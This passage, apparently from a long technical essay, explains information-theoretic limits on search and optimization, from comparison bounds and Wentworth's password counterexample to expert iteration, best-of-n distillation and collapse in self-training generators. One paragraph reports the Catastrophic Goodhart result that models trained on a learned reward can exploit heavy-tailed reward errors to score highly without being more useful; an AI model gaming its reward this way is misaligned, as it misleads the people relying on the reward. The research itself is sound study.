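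Yueksel gives a second example with the same kind of unreliable test. Each of the two possible answers has a source task suited to checking it, and each task misses a wrong answer 1% of the time. A searcher who tests first can choose the source task that checks the answer the test favoured, and is wrong once in 10,000 cases. A searcher who must choose a source task before testing is wrong once in 200. Solving both source tasks beforehand removes this difference but requires solving one extra task. The preprint has no general formula for the outside information needed when tests make mistakes, so the figure of 15.6 bits applies only to exact tests.

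### Searching by comparison

Many search methods, including most evolutionary algorithms, use scores only to see which candidates are better. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, derived a limit for all methods of this kind. After n comparisons there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of results, so a method without random choices can end with at most 2ⁿ different answers. If the best candidate could be any of N, reaching it with probability 1 − δ takes at least

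n ≥ log₂ N + log₂(1 − δ)

comparisons, and random choices don't change this. For 2²⁰ candidates, certainty takes at least 20 comparisons and an even chance takes at least 19. With whole-string tests, by contrast, settling for an even chance cuts the number from 1,048,575 to 524,287.

The same argument works for continuous settings, such as temperatures or concentrations. Finding ten settings to within 1% of their ranges takes at least 57 comparisons. Each comparison reduces the smallest error a method can guarantee by at most about 7%, however the method chooses its candidates.

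An evaluation can take part in several comparisons, so the limit per evaluation is looser. Nine designs can be ranked in 362,880 ways and ten in about 3.6 million, so a method that used the full ranking could in principle identify one of a million candidates with ten evaluations. Teytaud and Gelly show that methods using full rankings can beat those that only record which candidates survive. But their fastest example uses a score built so that the ranking of the tested points encodes where the best point lies, and they describe it as of theoretical interest only.

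Methods that use only rankings also discard part of each score. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) shows that such methods can use at most a fraction (log₂ m)/H of the information in m independent scores, where H is the entropy of one score. With twenty evaluations and 10 bits per score, this limit is 43%. Teytaud and Gelly's limit on comparisons doesn't apply to methods that use the exact scores or their slopes. It also assumes that the best candidate could lie anywhere, so a generator with good prior knowledge can do better.

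### Diminishing returns near the optimum

Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, derived limits for problems in which the searcher can measure the score and its slope, usually with some noise, and tries to get close to the lowest point of a *convex* function. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum, so a search can't get stuck at a false one.

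Their method turns optimization into a guessing game. Choose N functions that differ enough that no point is nearly optimal for two of them, and let nature pick one at random. Anyone who can find a nearly optimal point can then tell which function nature picked, and must therefore have collected enough information to do so. If each measurement supplies at most C bits and the search may fail with probability δ, the number of measurements is at least

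T ≥ [(1 − δ) log₂ N − 1]/C

Identifying the right one of 2²⁰ possibilities with a 5% chance of failure takes at least 18 measurements if each can supply at most one bit. If each measurement is a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time, it can supply at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 34.

This bound counts every measurement at its full capacity, which is harder to reach as the search nears the optimum. Suppose the score is a parabola of known shape, and only the position of its lowest point is unknown. A single noiseless measurement of the slope gives that position exactly. With noise, the searcher has to distinguish between parabolas with nearby lowest points, which produce nearly the same readings everywhere. The information per measurement shrinks in proportion to the permitted error in the score, so halving that error takes about twice as many measurements. Raginsky and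 Rakhlin show that for convex functions that may have sharp corners, halving the error can take four times as many.

The bounds assume that the search stays within a limited region and that each measurement depends only on the function near the point tested. Real designs rarely have convex scores, but nearly equal designs are hard to tell apart whether or not the scores are convex. An experimenter refining an already good design with noisy trials should therefore expect each trial to give less information than the early ones did.

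## Can one bit of evidence buy more than one bit of optimization?

If each bit of information could improve the outcome by at most a fixed amount, a limit on the information in each trial would also limit progress. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured that a system that observes N additional bits about its environment can perform at most N additional bits of optimization.

To make this precise, Wentworth imagined giving the system a random goal G, which is a long string of fair coin flips. The system sees an observation O and takes an action A, which may depend on both G and O. The environment then turns A and O into an outcome Y. The system's bits of optimization are the most that someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone, or the largest I(G;Y) that any rule for choosing actions can achieve. A thermostat that can hold a room at any of eight temperatures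 has 3 bits, because the room's temperature reveals which of the eight somebody wanted. This quantity measures how wide a choice of outcomes the system has, whether or not any of them is good, and it differs from evaluation information, rarity, distribution shift and score gain.

The conjecture came from a simple example. Suppose O is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the action is also 0 or 1. The outcome is their *xor* (exclusive or), which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A system that can't see the coin gets each outcome half the time whatever it does, so it achieves zero bits of optimization. If it can see the coin, it can always produce the target outcome, so one bit of observation gives exactly one bit of optimization.

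Information theorists study the same situation as a problem in communication, where the goal is a message, the action is a signal and the observation describes the noise. In *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (2020), for instance, a helper sees the noise that a channel will add to the signal and sends the transmitter a description of it at a limited rate. The conjecture is true for a simple family of such channels, in which the signal and the noise Z are whole numbers from 0 to k − 1 and their sum wraps around like the hours on a clock. The coin example is the case k = 2. If the sender sees a description T of the noise that is N bits long, anyone who knows both G and T also knows the signal, and can be uncertain about the outcome only because of the noise. Therefore

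I(G;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|G) ≤ log₂ k − H(Z|T) ≤ [log₂ k − H(Z)] + N

The expression in brackets is the number of bits the sender could transmit without the description, so N bits of description let it transmit at most N more bits. The proof works because the noise shifts every signal by the same amount, and the sender can use the description only to cancel that shift.

### A parity check and a password

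The conjecture fails when the observation determines whether the action has any effect. Suppose the action is a 20-digit binary number, and a coin flip decides whether the environment accepts even numbers or odd ones. The outcome is the number itself if the environment accepts it, and 0 otherwise. A system that sees the coin can always choose among 2¹⁹ acceptable numbers, which gives it 19 bits. A system that can't see the coin has its number rejected half the time and gets only 10 bits on average. One observed bit therefore adds 9 bits of optimization. For an n-digit number, it raises the total from about n/2 bits to n − 1, nearly doubling it when n is large.

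Wentworth's own counterexample is more extreme. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Each action is a password guess and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome; otherwise the outcome is 0. Without knowing the password, the system guesses it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts and has about a billionth of a bit of optimization. Knowing the password raises this to a million bits, or 20,000 for each bit of the password.

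The value of a password bit depends on how many others the system already knows:

| Password bits known | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 977 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

The first thirty bits together buy less than one bit of optimization, while the last one buys half a million.

The million bits in the outcome come from the system's own goal, through an action long enough to express it, and not from the password. A button that opens a hundred doors at once would not be a counterexample, although it also has a large effect for little effort. The doors are either all open or all closed, so their state gives only one bit of information about what somebody wanted.

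### Does the lock count?

One objection to the password example is that a password has so much leverage only because somebody has already built a system that responds to it. If small pieces of information were this powerful everywhere, there would be magic words. But a few bits can also have great leverage in real cases, such as the Haber process, where naming the right catalyst takes very few bits and knowing it lets people make huge quantities of ammonia for fertilizer.

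One could reply that this knowledge of the laws of nature came from a long series of experiments, whose bits should all count too. But it's hard to know where to stop counting. If every successful batch of ammonia counts as another experiment confirming the law, the evidence will always exceed the results by definition.

Counting the bits needed to describe the rules of the world doesn't save the conjecture, because the laws of physics are regular and regular rules have short descriptions. Imagine a world that is a string of about a million bits, where each step swaps one pair of bits if two other bits have the right values. Describing a step takes 80 bits, 20 for each of the four positions. Moving a 1,000-bit message into place takes 1,000 steps, so listing them all takes 80,000 bits, far more than the 1,000 bits of optimization. But if the steps follow a regular pattern, an instruction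 to repeat the same step along the next thousand positions takes only about 90 bits.

One could also count everything, including the system itself, as part of the world. The system's way of choosing actions then shares all of its own entropy with the world, so the resulting limit is true but uninformative.

These replies are right that a few bits can have a large effect only if the world already contains a structure that amplifies them and the system knows how to use it. A pre-trained language model may be such a structure, since turning one into a useful assistant takes fairly little further training.

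### Each bit can at most double a payoff

As the password example suggests, each observed bit can at most double the expected payoff a system can achieve, if that payoff can't be negative. This limit doesn't hold for Wentworth's measure, because the bit in the coin example raised the total from 0 to 1, and doubling 0 gives 0.

Suppose a system receives a message with 2ᴺ possible values and acts on it. Now take a copy of the system that doesn't receive the message. It can pick one of the 2ᴺ values at random and act as if that were the message. Its guess is right with probability 2⁻ᴺ, whatever the true message is, and it then earns the same payoff as the original. When the guess is wrong, it earns at least zero. Therefore

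expected payoff with the message ≤ 2ᴺ × best expected payoff without it

The password example reaches this limit. If the payoff is 1 for delivering a particular message and 0 otherwise, the password raises the expected payoff from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1. The bound requires that payoffs are never negative. Someone who wins or loses one euro by betting on a coin flip expects to earn nothing without seeing the coin and one euro after seeing it, so no finite factor can bound the improvement.

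When the payoff is 1 for reaching a target and 0 for missing it, the expected payoff is the probability of success. N bits of evidence can raise that probability by a factor of at most 2ᴺ, or N bits on a logarithmic scale. In this sense, one bit of evidence provides at most one bit of optimization.

In best-of-8, the message is the winner's position among the eight draws. Guessing the position at random gives an ordinary draw from the generator, and the guess is right one time in eight. Best-of-8 therefore can't make any kind of design more than eight times as likely as in an ordinary draw, or raise the average of a non-negative score more than eightfold, even if the tests are noisy. It comes close to this limit when nearly every design is worthless. If one design in a thousand works, the best of eight works 7.97 times in a thousand.

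N in this bound is the number of possible messages, and replacing it with the mutual information would be a mistake. With 2²⁰ designs, a source like the earlier one, which gives the exact answer only half the time, supplies 10 bits on average but multiplies the chance of success by about 2¹⁹. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), a paper on how much secret information a system gives away, uses a measure called *min-capacity* that handles such cases. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of a sum, taken over all possible signals, of the highest probability each signal can have under any state of the world. The sum is the largest factor by which the signal can multiply a payoff, over all payoffs and all prior beliefs.

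Capacity and min-capacity differ even for a single test. A pass-or-fail test that errs 10% of the time has a capacity of 0.53 bits but a min-capacity of log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits. The 1.8 is the factor by which the test raises the chance of choosing correctly between two equally likely answers, from 50% to 90%.

Mutual information becomes the right measure when an investor keeps reinvesting the proceeds. Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* that each bit of information can at most double the factor by which the investor's wealth grows per round in the long run. Suppose a gambler bets on fair coin flips at even odds, with tips that are right 90% of the time. Betting everything each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.8 per round, but she will almost certainly go broke eventually. If she bets 80% of her money each time, her wealth grows in the long run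 by a factor of 1.44 per round. This is 2 to the power 0.53, and 0.53 bits is the mutual information between each tip and its coin flip.

### A limit on reducing entropy

Control theory has a theorem that looks like Wentworth's conjecture. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd compared *open-loop* controllers, which act without observing the system, with *closed-loop* controllers, which observe it first. They described feedback as essentially a zero-sum game, because each bit the controller gathers can remove at most one additional bit of entropy from the system.

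Let X be the system's initial state, X′ its final state and C the controller's action. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). In their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C)

where ΔH(open, max) is the greatest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve from any initial distribution of states.

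The proof looks at each action separately. Whenever a closed-loop controller takes action c, it is doing what an open-loop controller could do to a system whose states have the distribution p(x|c). It therefore removes at most ΔH(open, max) from the entropy that remains once c is known. Averaging over all actions gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open, max)

H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C), so the theorem follows.

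In the coin example, the available actions only swap the two states or leave them alone, so an open-loop controller can't reduce the entropy. A controller that sees the coin reduces it by 1 bit. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gathers 0.53 bits and reduces the entropy by the same amount.

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, uses an example with 32 strings of five binary digits to show why the baseline must allow the open-loop controller to start from a different distribution. If the controller names the current string correctly, the environment changes it to 00000. Otherwise, the environment changes it to one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the controller knows that the string is one of two equally likely candidates. If it observes which one, it gains 1 bit of information and can reduce the entropy from 1 bit to zero. If it has to guess, the final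 entropy is 3.48 bits. One bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits compared with the best guess from the same starting point. The theorem still holds because an open-loop controller that starts from a known string can keep the entropy at zero, which makes the baseline zero.

### Why the theorem and the counterexamples agree

Wentworth's measure counts the outcomes that a system could choose between, while entropy reduction measures how much more predictable the outcome becomes. Someone who knows the password can choose the outcome, but can hardly make it more predictable, because it is almost certainly 0 without the password.

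We can change the example so that the entropy does fall. Suppose the guarded region contains a million random bits, which the system can overwrite if it enters the right password. A system that observes the 50-bit password can then remove a million bits of entropy. But the baseline includes the case in which the password is always the same, and there an open-loop controller could also remove a million bits by entering that password every time. The baseline therefore already includes the leverage that critics wanted to attribute to the lock, and the theorem sets a limit of about 1,000,050 bits.

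This makes the theorem weak when the environment contains powerful mechanisms, but it can be weak in simpler cases too. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller uses 4 bits of information, but the theorem shows only that it used at least 1.17 bits, based on the entropy reduction. Entropy also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A greenhouse controller that turns off the heating in winter makes the harvest perfectly predictable by killing every plant, and it needs no information about the plants to do so. The tutorial lists a version of the theorem for expected utility as an open question for further research.

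Even the password example obeys a limit on distribution shift. *Do-Divergence* compares a system with a blind version that takes each action as often as the system does but ignores its observations. The KL divergence between their outcome distributions is at most the mutual information between the system's actions and observations. This follows from the data processing inequality, because both versions feed their actions and observations through the same environment. With the password, a particular message gets through every time, while a blind guesser succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence is exactly 50 bits. For best-of-8, the blind version picks one of the eight draws at random, so the distribution shift can't exceed 3 bits, and it is actually 1.74 bits.

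Some systems drift away from the desired state and need constant correction. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that a controller must gather information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if control stopped. They apply this to a single bit that flips at random, which the controller tries to keep at 0. If the bit flips once an hour on average, the controller needs at least 0.49 bits of information an hour to keep it at 0 for 70% of the time, 2.5 for 90% and 6.5 for 99%. A controller that gathers information at exactly the minimum rate will sometimes flip the bit from 0 to 1 by mistake, and avoiding all such errors would take more information for the same performance.

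### When bits limit the score

None of these results limits how much the score can improve in its own units. Such a limit exists if extreme scores are rare enough. A score is *sub-Gaussian* with spread σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or more precisely if

E[exp(λ(score − mean))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives a bound for choosing among several such scores, originally to limit overfitting to noisy data. If all the candidates have the same mean, the expected gain from selection is at most

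gain ≤ σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, in nats.

*The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) has a short proof of a general form of this bound. It starts from an inequality that holds for any λ > 0:

λ × gain ≤ I + ln E[exp(λ(score − mean))]

where the expectation on the right is for a candidate chosen without looking at the scores. For sub-Gaussian scores, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2I)/σ gives the bound.

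For best-of-8, I is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, so the gain can't exceed 2.04σ. The actual gain for normally distributed scores is 1.42σ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves a similar bound that uses distribution shift in place of I. The shift is 1.20 nats for best-of-8, which lowers the limit to 1.55σ.

| Candidates | Limit from I | Limit from distribution shift | Actual gain, normal scores | Actual gain, exponential scores |
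|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.04σ | 1.55σ | 1.42σ | 1.72σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 6.49σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 5.06σ | 4.86σ | 13.39σ |

With normal scores, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the winning score by only 1.62σ. The limit on the gain grows with the square root of the information, so doubling it takes four times as much information. This also means the maximum gain per bit is larger for smaller amounts of information. One bit allows a gain of up to 1.18σ, but a hundredth of a bit allows up to 0.118σ, which is ten times as much per bit.

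The gains in the exponential column exceed both limits because exponential scores aren't sub-Gaussian. The gain is above the limit from distribution shift with eight candidates, and also above the limit from I from 16 candidates on. Each doubling of the number of candidates eventually adds about 0.69σ, so the gain grows in proportion to the number of bits rather than its square root. With still heavier tails, the winner's expected score can grow exponentially with the number of bits. If the chance of scoring above x falls as x⁻¹·⁵, each doubling eventually multiplies it by about 1.59.

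*Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) notes that measurements in language processing and online recommendation often have long tails. It concludes that mutual information isn't fundamental to bounds of this kind, and that different tails call for different measures of dependence.

With a heavy enough tail, a tiny distribution shift can greatly raise the average score. Suppose the chance that a design scores above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. The average score is 2, and one design in a trillion scores above a million. If a modified generator produces such a design once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average score exceeds 1,000, but its distribution shift is 0.028 bits. If it instead produces a design scoring above a trillion once in every million attempts, the average exceeds a million and the shift falls to about 0.00006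 bits.

But getting a small number of bits can take a large number of tests. Random search would need about a trillion tests to find a design that scores above a million. Even if the experimenter needed such a design for only one output in a thousand, the average would be a billion tests per output. With eight tests, the winner's average score is still at most 16 by the guessing argument, eight times the generator's average.

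A large gain in score from a small distribution shift is dangerous if the score only estimates what people want. When developers train language models on a reward learned from human judgments, they often penalize distribution shift to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if those errors have heavy tails, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can make the optimal model arbitrarily useful. Kwa and his co-authors tested existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors.

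## What happens when selected outcomes are trained into the generator?

With a fixed generator, each extra bit of rarity doubles the number of evaluations needed. Expert iteration changes the generator between rounds, so that later evaluations start from better designs. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw k designs from the current generator.
2. Test all k and keep the best.
3. Repeat with fresh draws until there are m winners, which takes k × m evaluations.
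4. Retrain the generator to give the winners, and designs like them, a higher probability.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes the pass-or-fail version, *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, in which a language model samples solutions to problems and then trains on the correct ones.

### Ten rounds of best-of-4

Suppose step 4 worked perfectly, so that the new generator produced each design exactly as often as best-of-k selected it. Let u again be the share of the original base distribution's output that a given design beats. That design beats a single base draw with probability u, and the best of four with probability u⁴. After perfect distillation of best-of-4, it beats a single draw from the new generator with probability u⁴, so it beats the best of four new draws with probability (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶. Two rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-16,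 and T rounds of best-of-k equal one round of best-of-kᵀ. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method for language models on this identity.

The table shows the ideal case with four draws per winner and 50 winners per round.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Evaluations | Average rarity | Distribution shift | Selection information, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
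| 1 | Best of 4 | 200 | 3.0 bits | 0.9 bits | 100 bits |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 400 | 4.9 bits | 2.6 bits | 200 bits |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 8.6 bits | 500 bits |
| 10 | Best of 1,048,576 | 2,000 | 20.8 bits | 18.6 bits | 1,000 bits |

After ten rounds and 2,000 evaluations, a draw from the generator is on average as good as the best of about a million draws from the original. Spending all 2,000 evaluations in a single round would produce a winner with an average rarity of only 11.8 bits.

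Training on the winners stays within the information limits. Identifying the winner in each group of four supplies up to 2 bits, so 500 groups supply up to 1,000 bits. That is half a bit per evaluation and 48 times the final rarity. The result is also well within the limit from the guessing argument, since a 1,000-bit record could multiply the probability of a design by up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and ten rounds multiply it by at most 2²⁰. Training reduces the number of evaluations needed. Whether the extra rarity counts as added optimization is a separate question.

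The shift in the table comes from the earlier best-of-n formula with n = kᵀ:

D = ln kᵀ − (kᵀ − 1)/kᵀ nats

The formula is exact for a continuous range of designs without ties. Otherwise it is the upper bound of Beirami and colleagues, which is close to the actual shift when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. This condition gets harder to meet with each round. After ten rounds, n² is about a trillion, so every design's base probability must be far below one in a trillion. Long texts usually meet this condition, but a catalogue of a million equally likely designs doesn't. After eleven rounds, the formula gives 20.6 bits for that catalogue, although the shift can't exceed 20 bits.

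Adding up the shifts from the separate rounds also gives the wrong total, because KL divergences measured from different starting points don't sum to the overall divergence. Each round moves the generator 0.92 bits from where the previous round left it, so the sum over ten rounds is 9.2 bits, about half the true total.

Sessa and colleagues tested this compounding on text summaries scored by a neural network. Models that distilled a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped improving, with best-of-4 stopping first. Models that repeatedly distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept improving, and for a given distribution shift their reward was about the same as with the single-round method. So compounding can work in practice, at least when scores are easy to obtain. The version that Google DeepMind used to train some of its Gemma models scores three texts for each of 128 prompts at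 every training step. That is 384 scores per step, so six steps use more scores than the ten-round example.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies this kind of training to a voice assistant. Best-of-n can't choose a reply until the candidates are complete, which is too slow for live speech, so the developers distill the selection into the model. They train on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies, which also makes use of some of the rejected ones. Here too, the scores come from a model that predicts how valuable each reply will be.

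### How many winners are enough?

Training on fifty winners fits the generator fairly well to what good designs have in common, but eight greenhouse trials a year would supply only two winners, each the best of four designs.

In the 20-digit string example, training on only two winners can permanently remove the right value for some digits. Suppose the score is the number of right digits, and the generator learns a separate frequency for each digit. The best of four random strings has 12.3 right digits on average, so each of its digits is right about 61% of the time. With two such winners, there is a 15% chance that both have a given digit wrong, which affects three of the 20 digits on average. The retrained generator then never proposes the right value for those digits, so later rounds can't recover it. With 50 winners, this practically never happens in the first round.

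Computer scientists call methods that sample from a probability model, select some of the samples and refit the model to them *estimation-of-distribution algorithms*. They call this kind of accident *genetic drift*, which *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) defines as the model's frequencies moving because small random changes accumulate, not because of feedback from the score. Drift also affects digits that make no difference to the score. If such a digit is 1 with frequency p, its variance p(1 − p) shrinks on average by a fraction 1/m in each round with m winners. After ten rounds, an average of 82% of the variance remains with 50 winners per round, and 0.1% with two.

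Any fixed number of winners eventually removes all of this variety. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) simulated repeated training on a model's own samples without any selection. The models still collapsed completely when the number of samples per round grew in proportion to the round number, but the error stayed bounded when it grew with the square of the round number. The digit example suggests why. The losses of 1/m add up without limit if m grows linearly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, but their total stays finite if m grows with the square, as in 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ….

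How many samples a round needs depends on the score. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) cites an analysis by Shapiro in which the minimum grows with the square root of the string's length if the score counts correct digits, and exponentially with the length if only one string scores at all. Samples larger than necessary waste time, according to Doerr and Zheng's *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2020), because without drift the running time is often roughly proportional to the sample size. Their algorithm abandons runs that have probably drifted and starts again with a larger sample. Restarting is reasonable for a computer program but expensive for greenhouse experiments.

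Smaller updates also reduce drift, but they require more rounds. If the new generator is 80% the old one and 20% the winners' distribution, each round of best-of-4 selection multiplies the probability of a rare top design by 1.6 instead of 4. Raising that probability a millionfold then takes about 30 rounds instead of 10.

A pre-trained language model already encodes much about which features go together, so it may need fewer selected outcomes than one trained from scratch. Its errors still depend on the sample size. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses language models that learn from their own judgments of their answers, and proves an error bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples per round. Cutting 50 samples to two would make such a bound about five times as large.

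### Reaching designs that nobody has tested

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) compares drawing all samples from the starting model with drawing the same number in rounds from successively updated models. The updated models find useful answers more often when the starting model has a small but nonzero chance of producing them. If that chance is zero, neither method can find them, because reweighting can't raise a probability of zero.

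A probability above zero isn't enough either. The first 200 draws in the ten-round example have only a 0.02% chance of including a one-in-a-million design. The generator therefore has to learn from ordinary winners what makes a design good, and so raise the probability of such rare designs before anyone has tested one.

Suppose instead that the generator memorizes its 50 winners. In the second round it can propose only those 50 designs, so the remaining 1,800 evaluations find nothing better than the best of the first 200, which has an average rarity of 8.5 bits. This is worse than not training and spending all 2,000 evaluations on the original generator, which gave 11.8 bits, and much worse than perfect distillation, which gave 20.8 bits.

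Where a generator falls between these figures depends on how the score relates to the design. If the score counts correct digits, the winners show which digits to prefer, and a generator that learns each digit separately can improve faster than the kᵀ formula predicts because it combines digits from different winners. If only one exact string works, nearly every group of four is a tie between failures, and the winner gives no information about the right string beyond ruling itself out. The 2,000 evaluations then have about a 0.2% chance of including the right string, which matches the earlier limit for testing whole strings.

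With a pass-or-fail test, the compounding also stops once the generator produces only passing designs. Fitting it perfectly to the designs that passed achieves this in one round. If 1% of the original designs passed, that round shifts the generator by 6.6 bits, and further rounds add nothing because every passing design gets the same result.

### Ranking errors

The kᵀ formula also assumes that selection always picks the best design in each group. This is harder in later rounds because the remaining designs are more alike. If scores start out normally distributed, ten ideal rounds reduce their standard deviation to about a quarter of its original value. Suppose the measurement error is half the original standard deviation. In the first round, selection achieves about 89% of the gain it would achieve without errors. After ten rounds, the error is about twice the standard deviation of the remaining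 scores, and selection achieves only about 45% of the error-free gain. Repeating measurements would reduce the error but use more evaluations.

Even so, training toward several small selections in turn tolerates errors better than training directly toward one large selection. Best-of-n weights each design by uⁿ⁻¹, so errors in u matter more as n grows. Suppose a design beats 99% of the generator's output (u = 0.99), but a small sample suggests 95%. The mistake lowers the design's weight by 12% when n = 4 and by a factor of 59 when n = 100. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason for iterating with a small n.

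### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied the long-run effect of repeatedly training a generator on selected outputs. Their motivating example was image generators that offer several pictures and later train on the ones people pick. In their model, a user sees K samples and picks one, with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the sample's reward. The next generator fits the distribution of picked samples exactly.

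They proved that the average of eʳ rises in each round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × Var(eʳ)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward available. Progress therefore depends on variety. For example, suppose there are two kinds of picture, users see two pictures at a time, and they prefer the better kind two times in three. The better kind's share rises from 50% to 58% in one round, but from 90% to only 93%, and from 99% to 99.3%.

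In the limit, the variance vanishes and the generator produces only outputs with the highest reward. If the original generator gave these outputs positive total probability, selection alone leaves their relative proportions unchanged.

The experiments used a generator of small images in ten categories. In each round, it produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator soon produced only aeroplanes, as intended. A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the category. The number of images in each category still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

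Mixing the original data back in keeps the generator stable, but it also limits the compounding. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if the training set contains λ selected samples for every original one, and λ < 1/(K − 1), the distribution shift never exceeds

−ln[1 − λ(K − 1)] nats

With K = 4 and one selected sample for every five original ones, the limit is 1.3 bits, regardless of the number of rounds. Ten rounds without the original data could reach 18.6 bits.

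*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) covers users who differ in taste and choose inconsistently. Without original data, the loop still converges, but small errors in the reward can change what it converges to. For large K, a difference of 0.1 in reward between two designs multiplies the odds between them by e^0.1 in every round. If the designs are equally good and the difference is an error, 50 rounds turn even odds into 148 to 1. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop is stable if original data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training set, or 75% for K = 4. A small share may not help much, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect an image generator against deliberately misleading selections.

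Selecting with two different rewards can preserve some variety even without original data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, considered a loop that chooses at random between two rewards each time it selects a sample. If the rewards favour clearly different outputs, both kinds survive, roughly in proportion to how often the loop uses each reward. Outputs that neither reward favours still disappear. The proof assumes that each new generator fits the selected distribution exactly, so it does not account for drift.

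People's preferences may change as they see more of a generator's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, showed that almost any output can then become permanently dominant if, at the start, the generator produces it most of the time and people's preferences lie close to it. Enough original data removes this dependence on the starting point. The problem doesn't arise when the score is a crop yield or a proof checker's verdict, because neither changes with the number of similar designs that came before.

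### Loss of diversity in language models

Exact distillation would preserve the relative probabilities of equally good answers, but actual training often doesn't. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning is more likely to reinforce correct answers that the base model produced often.

Limited sampling has a similar effect. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) gives the probability that a question enters the training set after m attempts as 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, where α is the chance that one attempt passes. With eight attempts, this is 99.6% for a question the model solves half the time and 7.7% for one it solves 1% of the time. The same formula applies to each correct solution to a question, so unusual correct solutions rarely get into the training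 set.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with repeated sampling from the untrained model, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It counted how many training questions each method had solved at least once after the same number of answers. Reinforcement learning had solved more at first but eventually fell behind. Its answers also became less varied on questions the model had never solved, where it had no correct answer to converge on. For a hard problem, a few rounds of training can therefore make the first success less likely.

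The effect depends on the training method. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trained models to shorten formal mathematical proofs. Expert iteration gave better results when the model could make 32 attempts and keep the best, while reinforcement learning gave better results from a single attempt. During reinforcement learning, the single-attempt result gradually approached the best-of-32 result, which improved little. An experimenter who can run only one more test would want the model trained with reinforcement learning, but one who plans further rounds of selection has reason to prefer the model trained with expert iteration.

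Training only on winners gives the model no information about what to avoid. *SIFR* (2026) cites this as one of two reasons why repeated training on high-reward images fails in practice, along with collapse onto the highest-scoring outputs. Training only on winners also discards more than half of the 4.6 bits in a full ranking of four designs.

More varied training data can also help. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* had models generate deliberately different approaches to each competitive programming or story planning problem. Models trained on these approaches did better with repeated attempts than models trained on independent samples, and were a better starting point for reinforcement learning. This was true even when independent sampling had found more correct answers.

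Another option is to keep using best-of-n after training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a generator to do well when someone will select the best of its n proposals. The generator learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and the variety increases with n. This suits an experimenter who can test eight designs at once, because testing eight near-copies of the current favourite would reveal little more than testing one.

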